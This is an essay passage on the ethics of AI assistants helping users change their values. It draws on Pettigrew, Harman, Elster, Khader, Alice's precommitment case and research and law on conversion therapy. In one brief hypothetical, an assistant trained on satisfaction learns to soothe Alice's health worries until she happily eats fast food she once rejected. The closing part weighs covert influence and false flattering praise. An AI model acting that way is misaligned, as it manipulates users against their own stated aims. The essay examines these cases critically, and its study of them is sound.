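Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, proposes combining the values of the earlier and later selves. In a short account of his book, he describes himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. The present self decides for all of them. It uses its own estimates of how likely each outcome is, because all the selves want accurate beliefs and its estimates already reflect what it knows. It then takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities, the numbers that represent how much each self values an outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected average.

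Suppose the lawyer now rates staying at her firm 8 and teaching 4. If she stays, her later self will rate staying 6, because she will be a little bored with the work. If she changes, her later self will rate teaching 9. This example leaves out her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w and her later self a weight of 1 − w.

| Option | Present rating | Later rating, if she takes it | Weighted score |
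|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the firm | 8 | 6 | 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w |
| Change and teach | 4 | 9 | 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w |

Changing scores higher than staying when 9 − 5w is greater than 6 + 2w, which is true when w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights (w = 0.5), staying scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. If w falls to 0.4, changing scores higher, by 7 to 6.8, so a small shift in the weight reverses the advice.

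Pettigrew's own example works the same way. Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and becoming a police officer, which she now rates 5 and 3. Conservation work would leave her values as they are, but police work would teach her to value conformity, and she would then rate being a police officer 10. She should join the police if the weight on her present self is below 5/7. This threshold is higher than the lawyer's because Aneri would gain more by her later values and lose less by her present ones.

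Unlike Aneri, the lawyer has asked to change, and it isn't clear where that wish belongs in the table. Her 4 for teaching may reflect only how the job looks to someone who still cares about status. If her wish to be a different sort of person adds 2 points, changing scores 9 − 3w and beats staying whenever w is below 3/5, so equal weights now favour changing. Pettigrew discusses a similar case, that of Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value it slightly less. Pettigrew thinks such higher-order wishes should count, but he rejects a rule that gives them a veto over everything else a person values. An assistant that asked the lawyer to rate the two careers but ignored her wish to change would be biased towards leaving her where she is.

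### Choosing the weight

Pettigrew finds almost no rational requirements on how much weight to give each self, though he suggests some considerations. Most of them draw on Parfit's idea that people have reason to care more about the selves they are more closely connected to. A self may deserve more weight because it shares the present self's memories and beliefs, or because it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. It may also deserve more weight because its values are similar to the present self's, at least on the matters the decision affects. This last consideration helps with the oppression case, since a future self who had come to admire the regime would get little weight.

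Giving less weight to a later self whose values are more distant creates a difficulty when the person asked for those values. The bigger the change the lawyer wants, the less the teacher's opinion would count, and the harder the change would be to justify. Distance is a good reason for suspicion when values drift or bend to fit a job, but a weaker one when the person wants to change that much. Measuring distance from the values the lawyer wants to have would solve this problem, but it would bring back something close to the veto that Pettigrew rejected.

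Parfit had a more general objection to half measures of this kind. Someone might give weight to their future values out of humility, because they have no reason to think they are more likely to be right now than later, but the same humility applies to other people's values. If the lawyer should give weight to a future self whose values she rejects, she should give as much to a well-informed neighbour whose values she rejects. Pettigrew could answer that she will live the teacher's life and not the neighbour's. That is a good answer when the change concerns what she will enjoy, but it is less convincing for the unbeliever, since living as a believer doesn't make the belief more likely to be true.

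Pettigrew wrote his rule for people making their own decisions, and an assistant that set the weight w at 0.4 without telling the lawyer would be making her decision for her. Few people can say what weight they give their future selves, but the lawyer may be able to answer if the assistant asks whether her present view of the two careers should count for more or less than the view of the teacher she hopes to become.

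### Putting both selves on one scale

The weights are meaningful only if the lawyer's 8 and the teacher's 9 are on the same scale. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, face this problem when they compare different people, and Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising it about different selves. Suppose the teacher is just more effusive than the lawyer, and her 9 corresponds to a 7 on the lawyer's scale. Changing then scores 7 − 3w, which is higher than the score for staying only if w is below 1/5. If her 9 corresponds to a 6, staying scores higher for every w above zero. An error of two or three points in converting between the scales can therefore matter as much as the choice of w.

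Pettigrew reviews several methods that economists and philosophers have proposed to compare how much different people value things. The simplest gives everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best a 1. But then someone could make a lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by imagining worse tortures, since each one would push everything else up the scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself as each person in each situation and ranking the results. That requires the kind of imagination that Paul says people lack before a transformative experience.

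Another solution is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves and use them as fixed points. Pettigrew argues that this fails because a full description of any outcome has to include Aneri's career, and her view of her career has changed. This applies even to eating chocolate ice cream, which she will presumably like as much after joining the police as before. The difference the ice cream makes to her day stays the same, but that fixes only the size of a unit on each self's scale of value, not the zero point.

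His own solution is to compare differences. The lawyer who has become a teacher might judge that she values teaching more than she used to, and that the increase equals the gap her old values put between a good year at the firm and a mediocre one. Two such judgements would fix the scale, and people do seem able to make them roughly. But the person best placed to make them is the teacher who remembers being the lawyer, and she doesn't exist yet when the lawyer has to decide, so the lawyer can only guess. An assistant that told her teaching rated a 9 would be giving her a precise number for something nobody has measured.

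### Being glad afterwards

The lawyer could avoid the arithmetic by asking which choice she will be glad she made, as people often do. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. But a fourteen-year-old girl could argue in the same way for having a baby now, since she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman takes it as uncontroversial that the girl should wait.

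Harman thinks the young mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists, even while admitting that her life would have gone better if she had waited. Before she conceives, however, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't have this reason to prefer having one now. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now, even if the person learns nothing misleading in between and her judgement doesn't get worse. Beliefs may work differently, because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, whereas what it makes sense to want depends partly on whom a person loves and who she has become.

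The girl could also end up glad of either choice. If she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can only just cope. A fifth would make the whole family worse off, but Mary would be gladder to have had the child than to have refrained, because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about a prudent decision. The same worry applies to the lawyer's table. Some of the teacher's 9 may come from attachment to particular pupils, whom she would never have missed if she had stayed at the firm.

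Harman's closest example to a requested value change is someone who considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority, but he knows that the army would make him tough and respectful and that he would come to value both traits. Harman argues that his future gladness isn't a good reason to join, though she admits that this is less obvious than in the girl's case. She thinks expecting to be glad is normally good evidence for a choice, but it may not be if the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. The same is true if the gladness would come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

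A successful change of values will often leave people unable to identify with who they would otherwise have been, so a user's thanks a year later are weaker evidence that the change was good than they might seem. But Harman says that gladness is a reliable sign when the facts that will make a person glad are the same facts that make the choice a good one. If the runner comes to love running, he will be glad because his mornings are pleasant and his health is good, and he already cares about both. The unbeliever may be glad for reasons that only a believer would accept, so expecting to be glad gives her much less reason to think the change is good.

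Harman may go too far in treating all later attachment alike. The student who learns to love classical music will be glad partly because she can now hear things she used to miss, and this seems different from being glad because she is used to her life. If the later self is a better judge, her approval should count for more, but the two selves often disagree about whether she is.

Later approval is even weaker evidence when the helper brought about the change. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about choices that transform people, so that they look back with different values from the ones they had when they chose. Pettigrew applies her idea to nudges, small changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that if a nudge leads someone into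 a big decision, they may approve only because the decision changed their values. A company that used later satisfaction ratings to judge its assistant's help with value change would have the same problem.

### Binding the later self

People who don't trust their later selves can try to bind their later choices in advance, which is called precommitment. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* made Ulysses the standard example. In Homer, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas.

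Parfit discusses Ulysses together with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse him without believing that the smoker has become someone else, because addiction clouds judgement. Parfit says the same of severe stress and pain. Most people think that someone whose judgement is clear can always release others from their promises to him, which makes the Russian's case much harder than the smoker's.

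It can be difficult to tell whether a person's values have changed or he is acting against values he still holds. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change in preferences. Pettigrew thinks that a tempted person's values stay the same while something else drives what he does, which would explain why temptation feels like being pulled in two directions. He discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. Bill may be acting against his values or may have changed his mind, and he could use the same words either way.

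Psychiatric advance directives are the best-known use of precommitment in medicine. While they are well, a person records which treatments they would accept or refuse in a mental health crisis, and may name someone to decide for them. In a stronger version, often called a Ulysses contract, they ask clinicians to treat them even if they refuse during the crisis. The legal force of these documents varies by place, and clinicians can often override them in an emergency. American surveys have found that many more patients want a directive than have one.

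The case for such directives depends on conditions that the Russian's arrangement doesn't meet. The patient has usually been through a crisis before and knows how it affects their thinking. They also expect to recover, and can then change the directive if they think it was a mistake. The Russian has never been middle-aged, and if his ideals fade he doesn't expect them to return.

Pettigrew would let people bind their later selves even without illness or temptation. His example is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires. The choice is irreversible, and Fernando expects that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because a later self whose values differ so much should get less weight. This is easier to accept because Fernando keeps nine tenths of his pension. Beck's complaint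 still has some force, because the retired Fernando will have to do without the money.

### Alice's two requests

Carroll and colleagues apply the problem to AI assistants. In their example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food and disregard her earlier instruction.

The assistant has a good case for obeying the earlier Alice, who foresaw this request and told it how to respond. If it gives in the first time she asks, her instruction was useless. Like the smoker, the later Alice may well still be committed to her health and just be hungry at the end of a long day. By the next morning, she could be annoyed that the assistant gave in.

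The case for the later Alice is that she is the one asking now, and she is an adult choosing her own dinner. A craving for chips doesn't impair judgment as a psychiatric crisis can. She may also have learned something since she gave the instruction, perhaps from a doctor who has relaxed her diet. The assistant can't refuse her on the grounds that she is now a different person, because the earlier Alice would then have had no right to decide what she eats. And if she is the same person, she can withdraw her own instruction.

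This argument seems strong enough to give the later Alice the last word whenever she has really reconsidered. But that doesn't mean the assistant should place the order the moment she asks. Unlike the Russian's wife, who can stop her husband from keeping his land, the assistant can't stop Alice from eating, since she can open a delivery app herself. Hesitating only delays her a little, which is roughly what the earlier Alice asked for. The assistant could remind her of the instruction, ask whether she wants to drop it or make an exception, and then accept her answer.

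Carroll and colleagues also describe a more troubling version. A company has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food regularly, feeling no guilt and truly satisfied. This would have horrified the earlier Alice. The later Alice's approval deserves much less weight here than in the first version, because the assistant produced it by working against what she had asked for.

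The paper doubts that any single rule can say which Alice an assistant should serve, but it points out that people manage to help each other acceptably without one. One way is to agree on the details beforehand. When Alice first gave her instruction, the assistant could have asked what she wanted it to do if she changed her mind. The earlier Alice wants protection from her cravings, and the later one wants a way out if she has honestly reconsidered. A waiting period gives each of them most of what she wants.

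For example, they could have agreed that Alice may cancel the rule at any time, but that the cancellation takes effect the next morning. They could have listed exceptions, such as birthdays and travel, and set a date after which the rule lapses unless she renews it. They could have agreed that new medical advice would end it at once. They could also have agreed that the assistant would refuse by reminding her of what she said, without lecturing her or pretending that the restaurant is closed.

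A waiting period works because cravings pass. It wouldn't have helped the young Russian, who wanted protection from a change of mind that would be calm, sincere and permanent. The lawyer could make a similar request after she starts teaching. She might tell the assistant never to help her apply to a law firm again, however good her reasons sound. The assistant could agree to remind her why she left and ask her to sleep on it. It shouldn't agree to refuse forever, because if she still wants to go back after a month of careful thought, she has as much right to decide then as she did when she gave the original instruction.

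## Preferences shaped by narrow options

The lawyer can choose either career, but the woman whose family bars her from working cannot choose to work, and she asks an assistant to help her stop wanting to. If the help works, her wants will match her circumstances, and by a measure of satisfied preferences she will be as well off as if her family had lifted the ban. Most people would feel that something had gone wrong. Philosophers explain this worry with the idea of an adaptive preference, one that a person holds because their options are narrow.

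### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. The book's title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued 2016), uses the fable against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. In their view, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

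The fox is wrong about the grapes, but there would be a problem even if he weren't. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton imagines a fox who simply stops wanting grapes. This fox has no false beliefs or unsatisfied desires, but Holton thinks he would still have been better off with the grapes. Holton adds that if people's desires adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying desires would give no guidance on which policy to choose.

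Elster objected to only some cases of people fitting their wants to the world. Stoics and Buddhists do it on purpose, which he called character planning. In the sour grapes fable, the fox's desire changes through a process he doesn't notice, "behind his back". Elster thought the results usually differ too. Unnoticed adaptation tends to go further than circumstances require, and it makes people think less of what they can't have. People who plan can stop at the right point, and they usually adapt by coming to think better of what is available.

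### Drawing the line more exactly

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, identified three versions of Elster's distinction between adaptation and character planning and rejected them all. The first is that adaptation is merely causal, but character planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but people also come to want food or sleep unconsciously, and nobody thinks worse of those desires. The third is that a higher-order desire directs character planning, while a mere drive directs adaptation.

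Colburn argues against the third version with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she has a strong higher-order desire to be free of such disobedient wants. If the higher-order desire wins, the result is character planning under the third version. But she may have that desire only because her society offers so little to an independent woman, in which case the higher-order desire is itself an adaptation to her limited options.

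Colburn proposes that an influence undermines autonomy when it can explain what someone wants only if it stays hidden from them. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. If someone tells them about the adverts, the adverts no longer explain the desire. They will either find some other reason to want ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. The fox is in the same position, because he couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach.

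Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looked instead at the resulting preferences, and argued that character planning leaves them coherent while sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the proposal, the fox changes his ranking of these grapes without rethinking what makes grapes good. A person who plans their character can revise the reasons as well as the ranking. Suppose the woman came to say she would hate working in a pharmacy, but still thought earning one's own living was among the best things in life and hoped her daughters would do it. Her view of her own case would clash with her view of everyone else's, the pattern Bovens associates with sour grapes.

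David Zimmerman objected that looking at the content of preferences misses some important kinds of adaptation. He seems right, because a strict enough upbringing can change a girl's reasons along with her preferences, so that they still fit together. Bovens's test may work better for sudden adaptations than for lifelong ones.

The woman openly tells the assistant that her family won't let her work and that wanting to is making her miserable. Because she names the cause herself, her wish to stop wanting a job looks like character planning on both Elster's account and Colburn's. But she may also hold an unexamined belief that a good daughter wouldn't want a career. Her openness shows that she knows which desire she wants to lose, but her wish to lose it could still come from that belief.

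The change itself could also happen without her noticing. Colburn mentions, in a footnote, someone who fails to change by their own efforts and turns to an expert in covert persuasion. That person decides openly to be changed by hidden methods. An assistant could easily become that expert, and it couldn't tell from her general request which methods she would accept.

Zimmerman also worried about what he called self-abnegation, in which people consciously try to get rid of desires that make them unhappy because their options are so limited. Nothing is hidden, so a test of openness can't distinguish it from a Stoic's self-discipline. The woman is asking for something close to self-abnegation. Her openness is a good answer to the charge that she is deceiving herself, but it doesn't show that the change would be good for her.

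### Whether the preference harms the person

Other philosophers ask how a preference affects a person's life. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people who live with hardship for long enough learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so measuring how far their wants are satisfied understates their deprivation. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, even though widows were an especially deprived group.

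In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described Indian women who had put up with violence or unequal pay without thinking they had a right to anything better. She listed central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, including good health, planning one's own life and seeking work on equal terms with others. Nussbaum thinks a preference deserves suspicion if it leads someone to accept going without one of these.

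Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) combines a test of effects with a test of origins. The adaptive preferences that concern her conflict with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for it, and would probably be given up if the person thought them over in better conditions. Khader wrote mainly for international development workers and warned them against treating the poor as dupes. Many people who seem to accept their own deprivation are making the best bargain they can. Anyone who suspects that a person's preference is adaptive should therefore start by talking with that person.

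The wish to stop wanting a career fits Khader's description quite well. Most accounts of flourishing include being able to earn money, the ban is a bad condition for forming any view about work, and the woman would presumably drop the wish if her family relented. On Khader's approach, this is a reason to talk to her and to improve her conditions, but it doesn't give an assistant permission to overrule her.

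### Where the tests go wrong

A test based on a preference's origins can reject preferences that are fine. Someone who grew up far from the sea may love hill walking and never have thought about sailing. His tastes have adapted to his options without his noticing, and there is nothing wrong with them. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we should use the person's own appraisal to tell them from the bad ones. If the hill walker learned how he came by his taste, he would still endorse it. Bruckner's answer is less convincing for Friedman's obedient wife, because the upbringing that gave her the preference also shaped her appraisal of it.

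A test based on flourishing can also condemn too much. A nun who fasts and owns nothing would fail a crude version. She passes Nussbaum's version, which concerns what people are able to do, because she could eat if she chose to. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, raised a harder objection. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they wouldn't choose to lose their disability, and outsiders often dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes pointed out that this explanation works only if disability makes a life worse, which is what these people deny. An outsider who starts from that assumption can therefore discount any amount of their testimony.

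Sen's widows and Barnes's disabled people both report being better off than an outsider would expect. The widows' reports are easier to check, because a doctor could have examined the women and found out whether they were ill, whereas no examination could show that someone is wrong to value the life they have. An assistant is probably more justified in correcting a user's beliefs about their health, legal rights or chances of finding a job than in telling them that their contentment isn't real.

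The flourishing test can also miss unfairness in how a preference was formed. A girl whose school steers her away from engineering may become a teacher, love the work and flourish. Her preference harms nothing on Nussbaum's list, but many people would still think the school wronged her. That wrong is a reason to change the school, but not to change what she wants now.

None of these tests seems reliable enough for an assistant to dismiss a user's wish based on a few messages. They are more useful for choosing what to ask. Using Bovens's test, the assistant could ask the woman whether she would want the same for her daughters, and using Khader's, what she would want if her family changed its mind.

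### Shrinking a desire to fit

Some requests to want less are easy. A forty-year-old who still wants to become a professional footballer would be better off without that desire, because he is too old and neither courage nor money can change that. Elster opens his chapter with a well-known prayer for the serenity to accept what can't be changed, the courage to change what can, and the wisdom to tell them apart. The footballer needs serenity, but it isn't clear what the woman needs, because she may not be able to lift the ban herself but the people who made it could.

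There is a good case for helping her. She is the one losing sleep, and she may have thought hard about her situation and concluded that it won't change for years. Nobody has a duty to stay miserable for the sake of others, and it would be cruel to tell her to keep suffering so that her desire stays authentic or her family feels some pressure. Even people who fight unjust rules often have to make peace with them in daily life.

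The case against helping her stop wanting to work is that bans sometimes end. Her father may die or her husband may lose his job, and the family could suddenly need her wages. If she had lost all interest in work by then, she might not notice that she was free to take a job. Elster observed that adaptation tends to overshoot, so she could lose the desire altogether when she only needs enough relief to live her life.

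It would help to separate what she feels from what she judges, as Watson separated wanting from valuing. She could stop longing for a job while still thinking that work would be good for her and that the ban is unfair. The assistant could help her find things to care about at home or among friends, and spend less time each day imagining job interviews. This fits the pattern Elster associated with character planning, because it raises her view of what she has without lowering her view of what she lacks. The assistant shouldn't tell her that careers are overrated, or that women like her are happier at home, because that would give her sour grapes instead of the relief she asked for.

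She might reply that half measures don't work and that she wants the desire gone. An assistant could reasonably tell her what she would be giving up, ask once whether she wants to keep some of it, and then take her answer seriously. It may also have to admit that it can't remove a desire on request. Elster later thought his earlier work had been too enthusiastic about people choosing their characters, and he called it hubris to suppose that they can fully control who they are.

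### Undoing a desire that narrow options produced

Now suppose she never sends the message, and the desire fades without help. Ten years later the family no longer minds what she does, but she doesn't want to do anything. She remembers wanting to be a pharmacist and suspects she stopped because of the ban. She asks the assistant to help her want it again.

This request is for the opposite change. In the first case, the ban may have produced the wish to change, but here it may have produced her lack of interest in work, and her wish to change is an attempt to get free of it. That makes this request easier to support, but her old ambition isn't necessarily her true self. She was twenty when she wanted to be a pharmacist, and most people drop some of the ambitions they had at that age without any ban.

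As in Colburn's cinema example, now that she suspects the cause of her indifference, the old explanation for it can't continue unchanged. She may find her own reasons for liking her present life, such as her garden, her children or the hours she keeps, or she may find none and resent the indifference as something her family did to her. An assistant can help her find out which is true by asking what she enjoyed about chemistry at school, or by suggesting that she spend a morning with someone who does the job. It shouldn't tell her that her contentment is only conditioning, because that would repeat the mistake Barnes complained about.

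If the ban were still in force, bringing the desire back would hurt, and only she would bear that pain. She should know this before she starts. She might still choose it, as some people would rather want something and go without than feel nothing.

### Widening her options

Much of the most useful help is the same for both requests and doesn't involve changing what she wants. The assistant could explain the local law on families that stop an adult from working or take her wages. It could look for courses she can take from home, work she could do for a few hours a week, and ways to hold some money in her own name. If one relative is more sympathetic, it could help her plan what to say to them. Local women's organisations may know of others who have done the same.

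Some of this could put her in danger. A family that forbids her to work may also read her phone, so the assistant should ask whether it is safe to discuss the subject before it sends a list of courses. If she describes threats or violence, her safety is most urgent, and a domestic abuse service will know more than an assistant about how to leave.

She doesn't have to want a career, and she can look at the courses and decide against all of them. If she were free to work and still preferred not to, the ban would explain her preference much less well, though habit could still be sustaining it. The assistant can offer to look into her options even if she asked only for peace of mind. If she says no, it shouldn't keep bringing up job adverts.

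### The man who wants to lose his attraction to men

The fifth request raises the same doubts about where a wish comes from, but researchers have also studied attempts to change sexual orientation. In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association produced the most thorough review by a professional body, examining 83 studies published between 1960 and 2007. Most of the better experiments dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and many used aversive methods such as electric shocks. Some men became less aroused by other men in the laboratory, but few became more attracted to women, and changes seldom carried over into ordinary life. None of the later studies had a design that could show whether treatment caused any change. The task force concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm.

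The best-known evidence on the other side was a 2003 study by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer. He interviewed 200 people by telephone who said that their sexual orientation had changed after therapy or religious counselling, and most described a shift towards attraction to the opposite sex. But Spitzer had recruited people who already claimed to have changed, many of them through organisations that promoted change, and he had no comparison group. In 2012 he apologised for the study and said that he had no way of knowing whether the accounts were true. People who have given up a great deal to change their orientation or their values have strong reasons to say that it worked.

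Evidence of harm comes mostly from surveys. Caitlin Ryan and colleagues (2020) asked 245 LGBT young adults in the United States about their teenage years. Of those who reported no efforts to change their orientation, 22 per cent had attempted suicide. The figure was 48 per cent among those whose parents had tried to change it, and 63 per cent among those whose parents had also sent them to a therapist or religious leader. John Blosnich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,518 lesbian, gay and bisexual adults, of whom 7 per cent had been through efforts to change their orientation. That group had nearly twice the odds of having ever seriously considered suicide, after the researchers adjusted for other bad experiences in childhood.

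These studies can't prove that change efforts caused the difference, because people who are already desperate may be more likely to seek them. The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed the second survey in 2022 and argued that much of the suicidal thinking began before the change efforts. Researchers can't ethically test whether the treatment causes harm by assigning people to it at random. But when a treatment has no good evidence of benefit, even limited evidence of harm makes it a bad choice, and the link with suicide is alarming even if only part of it is causal.

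Lesley's *The Invisible Child* quotes the American Counseling Association's statement on conversion therapy, which says that "there is no credible scientific data to support its effectiveness" and that it often causes psychological trauma. In Britain, BACP, a professional association for counsellors, opposes using therapy to change anyone's sexual orientation or gender identity.

### Where the law stands in 2026

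Most American laws on conversion therapy wouldn't apply to the man, because he is an adult. In June 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia barred licensed health providers from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *LGBTQ Youth* (2026). These rules don't cover clergy or anyone else without a state licence, so they presumably don't cover an AI assistant. Monideepa Becerra and Glenn Turner found only three jurisdictions whose laws covered people of all ages, according to Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

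The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) has put even these laws in doubt. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. She helps clients reach goals they set themselves, which for some include reducing unwanted attractions. The Court held, eight to one, that Colorado's ban restricted speech based on viewpoint when applied to her conversations with minors. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, so the state has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts. Its ruling concerned free speech and did not endorse the therapy.

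States have responded in different ways. Michigan agreed in July to stop enforcing its ban (Pluta, 2026, *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*). Colorado rewrote its law to bar licensed professionals from imposing any predetermined outcome on a minor, whatever its direction (League of Women Voters, *Colorado's Response to Chiles v. Salazar*). Survivors there can also sue licensed providers at any time (Toomer, 2026, *Colorado lawmakers approve new definition of 'conversion therapy' after Supreme Court ruling*).

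England and Wales may go further than most American states. The Cabinet Office's *Conversion Practices Draft Bill* (2026) would protect adults as well as children, would not allow consent as a defence, and sets a maximum sentence of five years. But the offence is narrow. The Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Draft equality impact assessment* (2026) lists three conditions that every case must meet: an intention to change someone's orientation or transgender identity, abusive conduct, and serious harm, alarm or distress as a result. In November the bill was still in pre-legislative scrutiny and the practices remained legal, according to *Conversion Practices Ban 101*, a guide from the campaign group Gendered Intelligence.

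The draft offence applies to conduct by a person and doesn't mention AI systems, so a court would have to decide how it applied to a company whose assistant did the same thing. Politely supplying a set of exercises would probably not meet the test of abuse. The law therefore doesn't settle most of the question, and an assistant could have good reasons to refuse even where no law requires it to.

### Inefficacy, harm and the source of the wish

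People who object to granting the man's request usually give several reasons at once, and a change in the facts could answer some of them but not others. The Scottish Government, for example, considered whether an adult's informed consent should be a defence and decided that this is extremely difficult to secure. It pointed to people who had agreed without knowing that change isn't possible or that they were likely to suffer serious lifelong harm. This objection is mainly that the attempt doesn't work and causes harm. If someone invented a safe method that worked, a doctor could explain it truthfully and the man could consent to it.

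Stonewall, a British campaign group, argues that consent can't be free when there is pressure, manipulation and an imbalance of power. This objection is about where the wish comes from, so a better method wouldn't remove it. If the man hates his attraction because his church taught him to, a safe pill would further the church's teaching as effectively as it fulfilled his wish. His higher-order desire would be like that of Friedman's obedient wife.

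The objection is serious, but many people move to a new city or give up a quarrel with their parents because of pressure, and nobody thinks that makes their decisions void. The wish to change whom one is attracted to also need not come from prejudice. If a safe method could change attraction in either direction, a straight woman might ask to be attracted to women because she was tired of dating men, and a man in a loving marriage might ask to desire his wife. An assistant that dismissed a user's judgement purely because of where he grew up would be treating him as Barnes says outsiders treat disabled people.

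If an effective and safe method existed, the case for refusing a well-informed adult would be much weaker. The assistant would still have good reason to ask what he feared would happen if he stayed as he was, and whether he would want the change if his family and church accepted him. If he said he would, it would be hard to explain why he may change his religion or his ambitions but not this.

A working method would also harm people who didn't want it. Parents could demand that their children take it, and people could tell a gay man who refused it that his troubles were now his own choice. These risks are a strong reason for strict rules on who could offer it, and especially for keeping it away from minors, but they have little to do with whether this man knows what he wants.

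If a user asks for help changing his sexual orientation, the assistant should tell him that no one has shown a reliable way to do it and that people who have tried report a good deal of harm. It should decline to write him a programme of exercises, because that would imply that they might work and leave him to blame himself when they failed. If he sounds suicidal, the assistant should address that first.

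The assistant can still help with much of what he may want. The American Psychological Association's task force noticed that some people valued change programmes for the company and the chance to talk about a conflict with their faith, and it thought therapy that didn't try to change them could offer both. The assistant could help him find a therapist who has no outcome in mind, or religious groups that welcome gay members. It could also help him think about what, if anything, to tell his family.

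He may say that he accepts his attraction but wants to live as a celibate because of his beliefs. This is a different request, much closer to that of the celibate in Watson's essay. The Office for Equality and Opportunity makes a similar distinction. Its bill leaves out suppression partly so that people can seek support to live by their religion. Gendered Intelligence counts attempts to suppress someone's sexuality as conversion practices and says that all forms cause lasting harm. Both positions have some merit, because a man can choose celibacy calmly or out of disgust at himself. An assistant could support the choice as it would any demanding religious practice, while asking now and then how he is and never agreeing that something is wrong with him.

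## Which means of changing a person's values are acceptable

A method of changing someone's values can be objectionable even when the goal isn't. Some of the experiments on changing men's sexual orientation used electric shocks, which would be a bad method whatever the goal. Objections to a method are easiest to see when nobody objects to the goal. The runner, for example, only wants to enjoy running, and an assistant could try to help him in at least six ways.

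| Means | What it acts on | Can he notice it? | Can he undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | His beliefs about running | Yes, and he can check it | Yes, by learning more |
| Arguing | His judgement of what is worthwhile | Yes, though not what the argument leaves out | Yes, by thinking again |
| Planning practice | Habit, skill and familiarity | Yes, though the liking may creep up on him | Mostly, by stopping |
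| Arranging his surroundings | What is easiest or most pleasant to do | At first, until he gets used to it | Yes, by putting things back |
| Repeated praise | His picture of himself and his wish for approval | He sees the praise, but not how far it moves him | With difficulty |
| Hidden influence he agreed to in advance | Whatever turns out to work | Not while it is happening | Only if he finds out what happened |

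An assistant that only gives information, which seems the safest means, still influences the user by choosing what to mention. A surgeon can truthfully say that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Arguments have the same weakness, since an assistant could give a runner ten true reasons to love running and never mention that he might prefer swimming.

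A practice plan for a man who wants to care more about running might have him run slowly with a friend and stop while he still wants to go on. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, propose that values change by an effortful route and an automatic one. Among the processes they list is consistency maintenance, which might explain why a man who has run every week since spring starts to feel that running matters to him. He knows he is following the plan, but he probably won't notice the change as it happens. If he dislikes the result, he can stop running, and his interest may fade, though that isn't guaranteed.

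The runner could arrange his surroundings by leaving his shoes by the bed or saving a favourite podcast for runs. He has little to complain about, because he makes these changes himself. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that arranging other people's surroundings is harmless because surroundings always influence people somehow. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but one of them still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

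Praise is harder to judge. If the assistant tells a runner that he kept a steadier pace than last week, and he did, the praise is also information. If it tells him after every run that he is a natural when he isn't, the praise can feel the same to him, but it gives him a false, flattering picture of himself that he may not want to give up.

Suppose he uses the last and most open-ended method, which is to tell the assistant to work on him without saying how. It might start mentioning friends of his who run, describe early mornings more warmly, or send its reminders when he is lonely and most wants company. He knows the assistant is trying to influence him, but he can't tell which remarks are part of the attempt.

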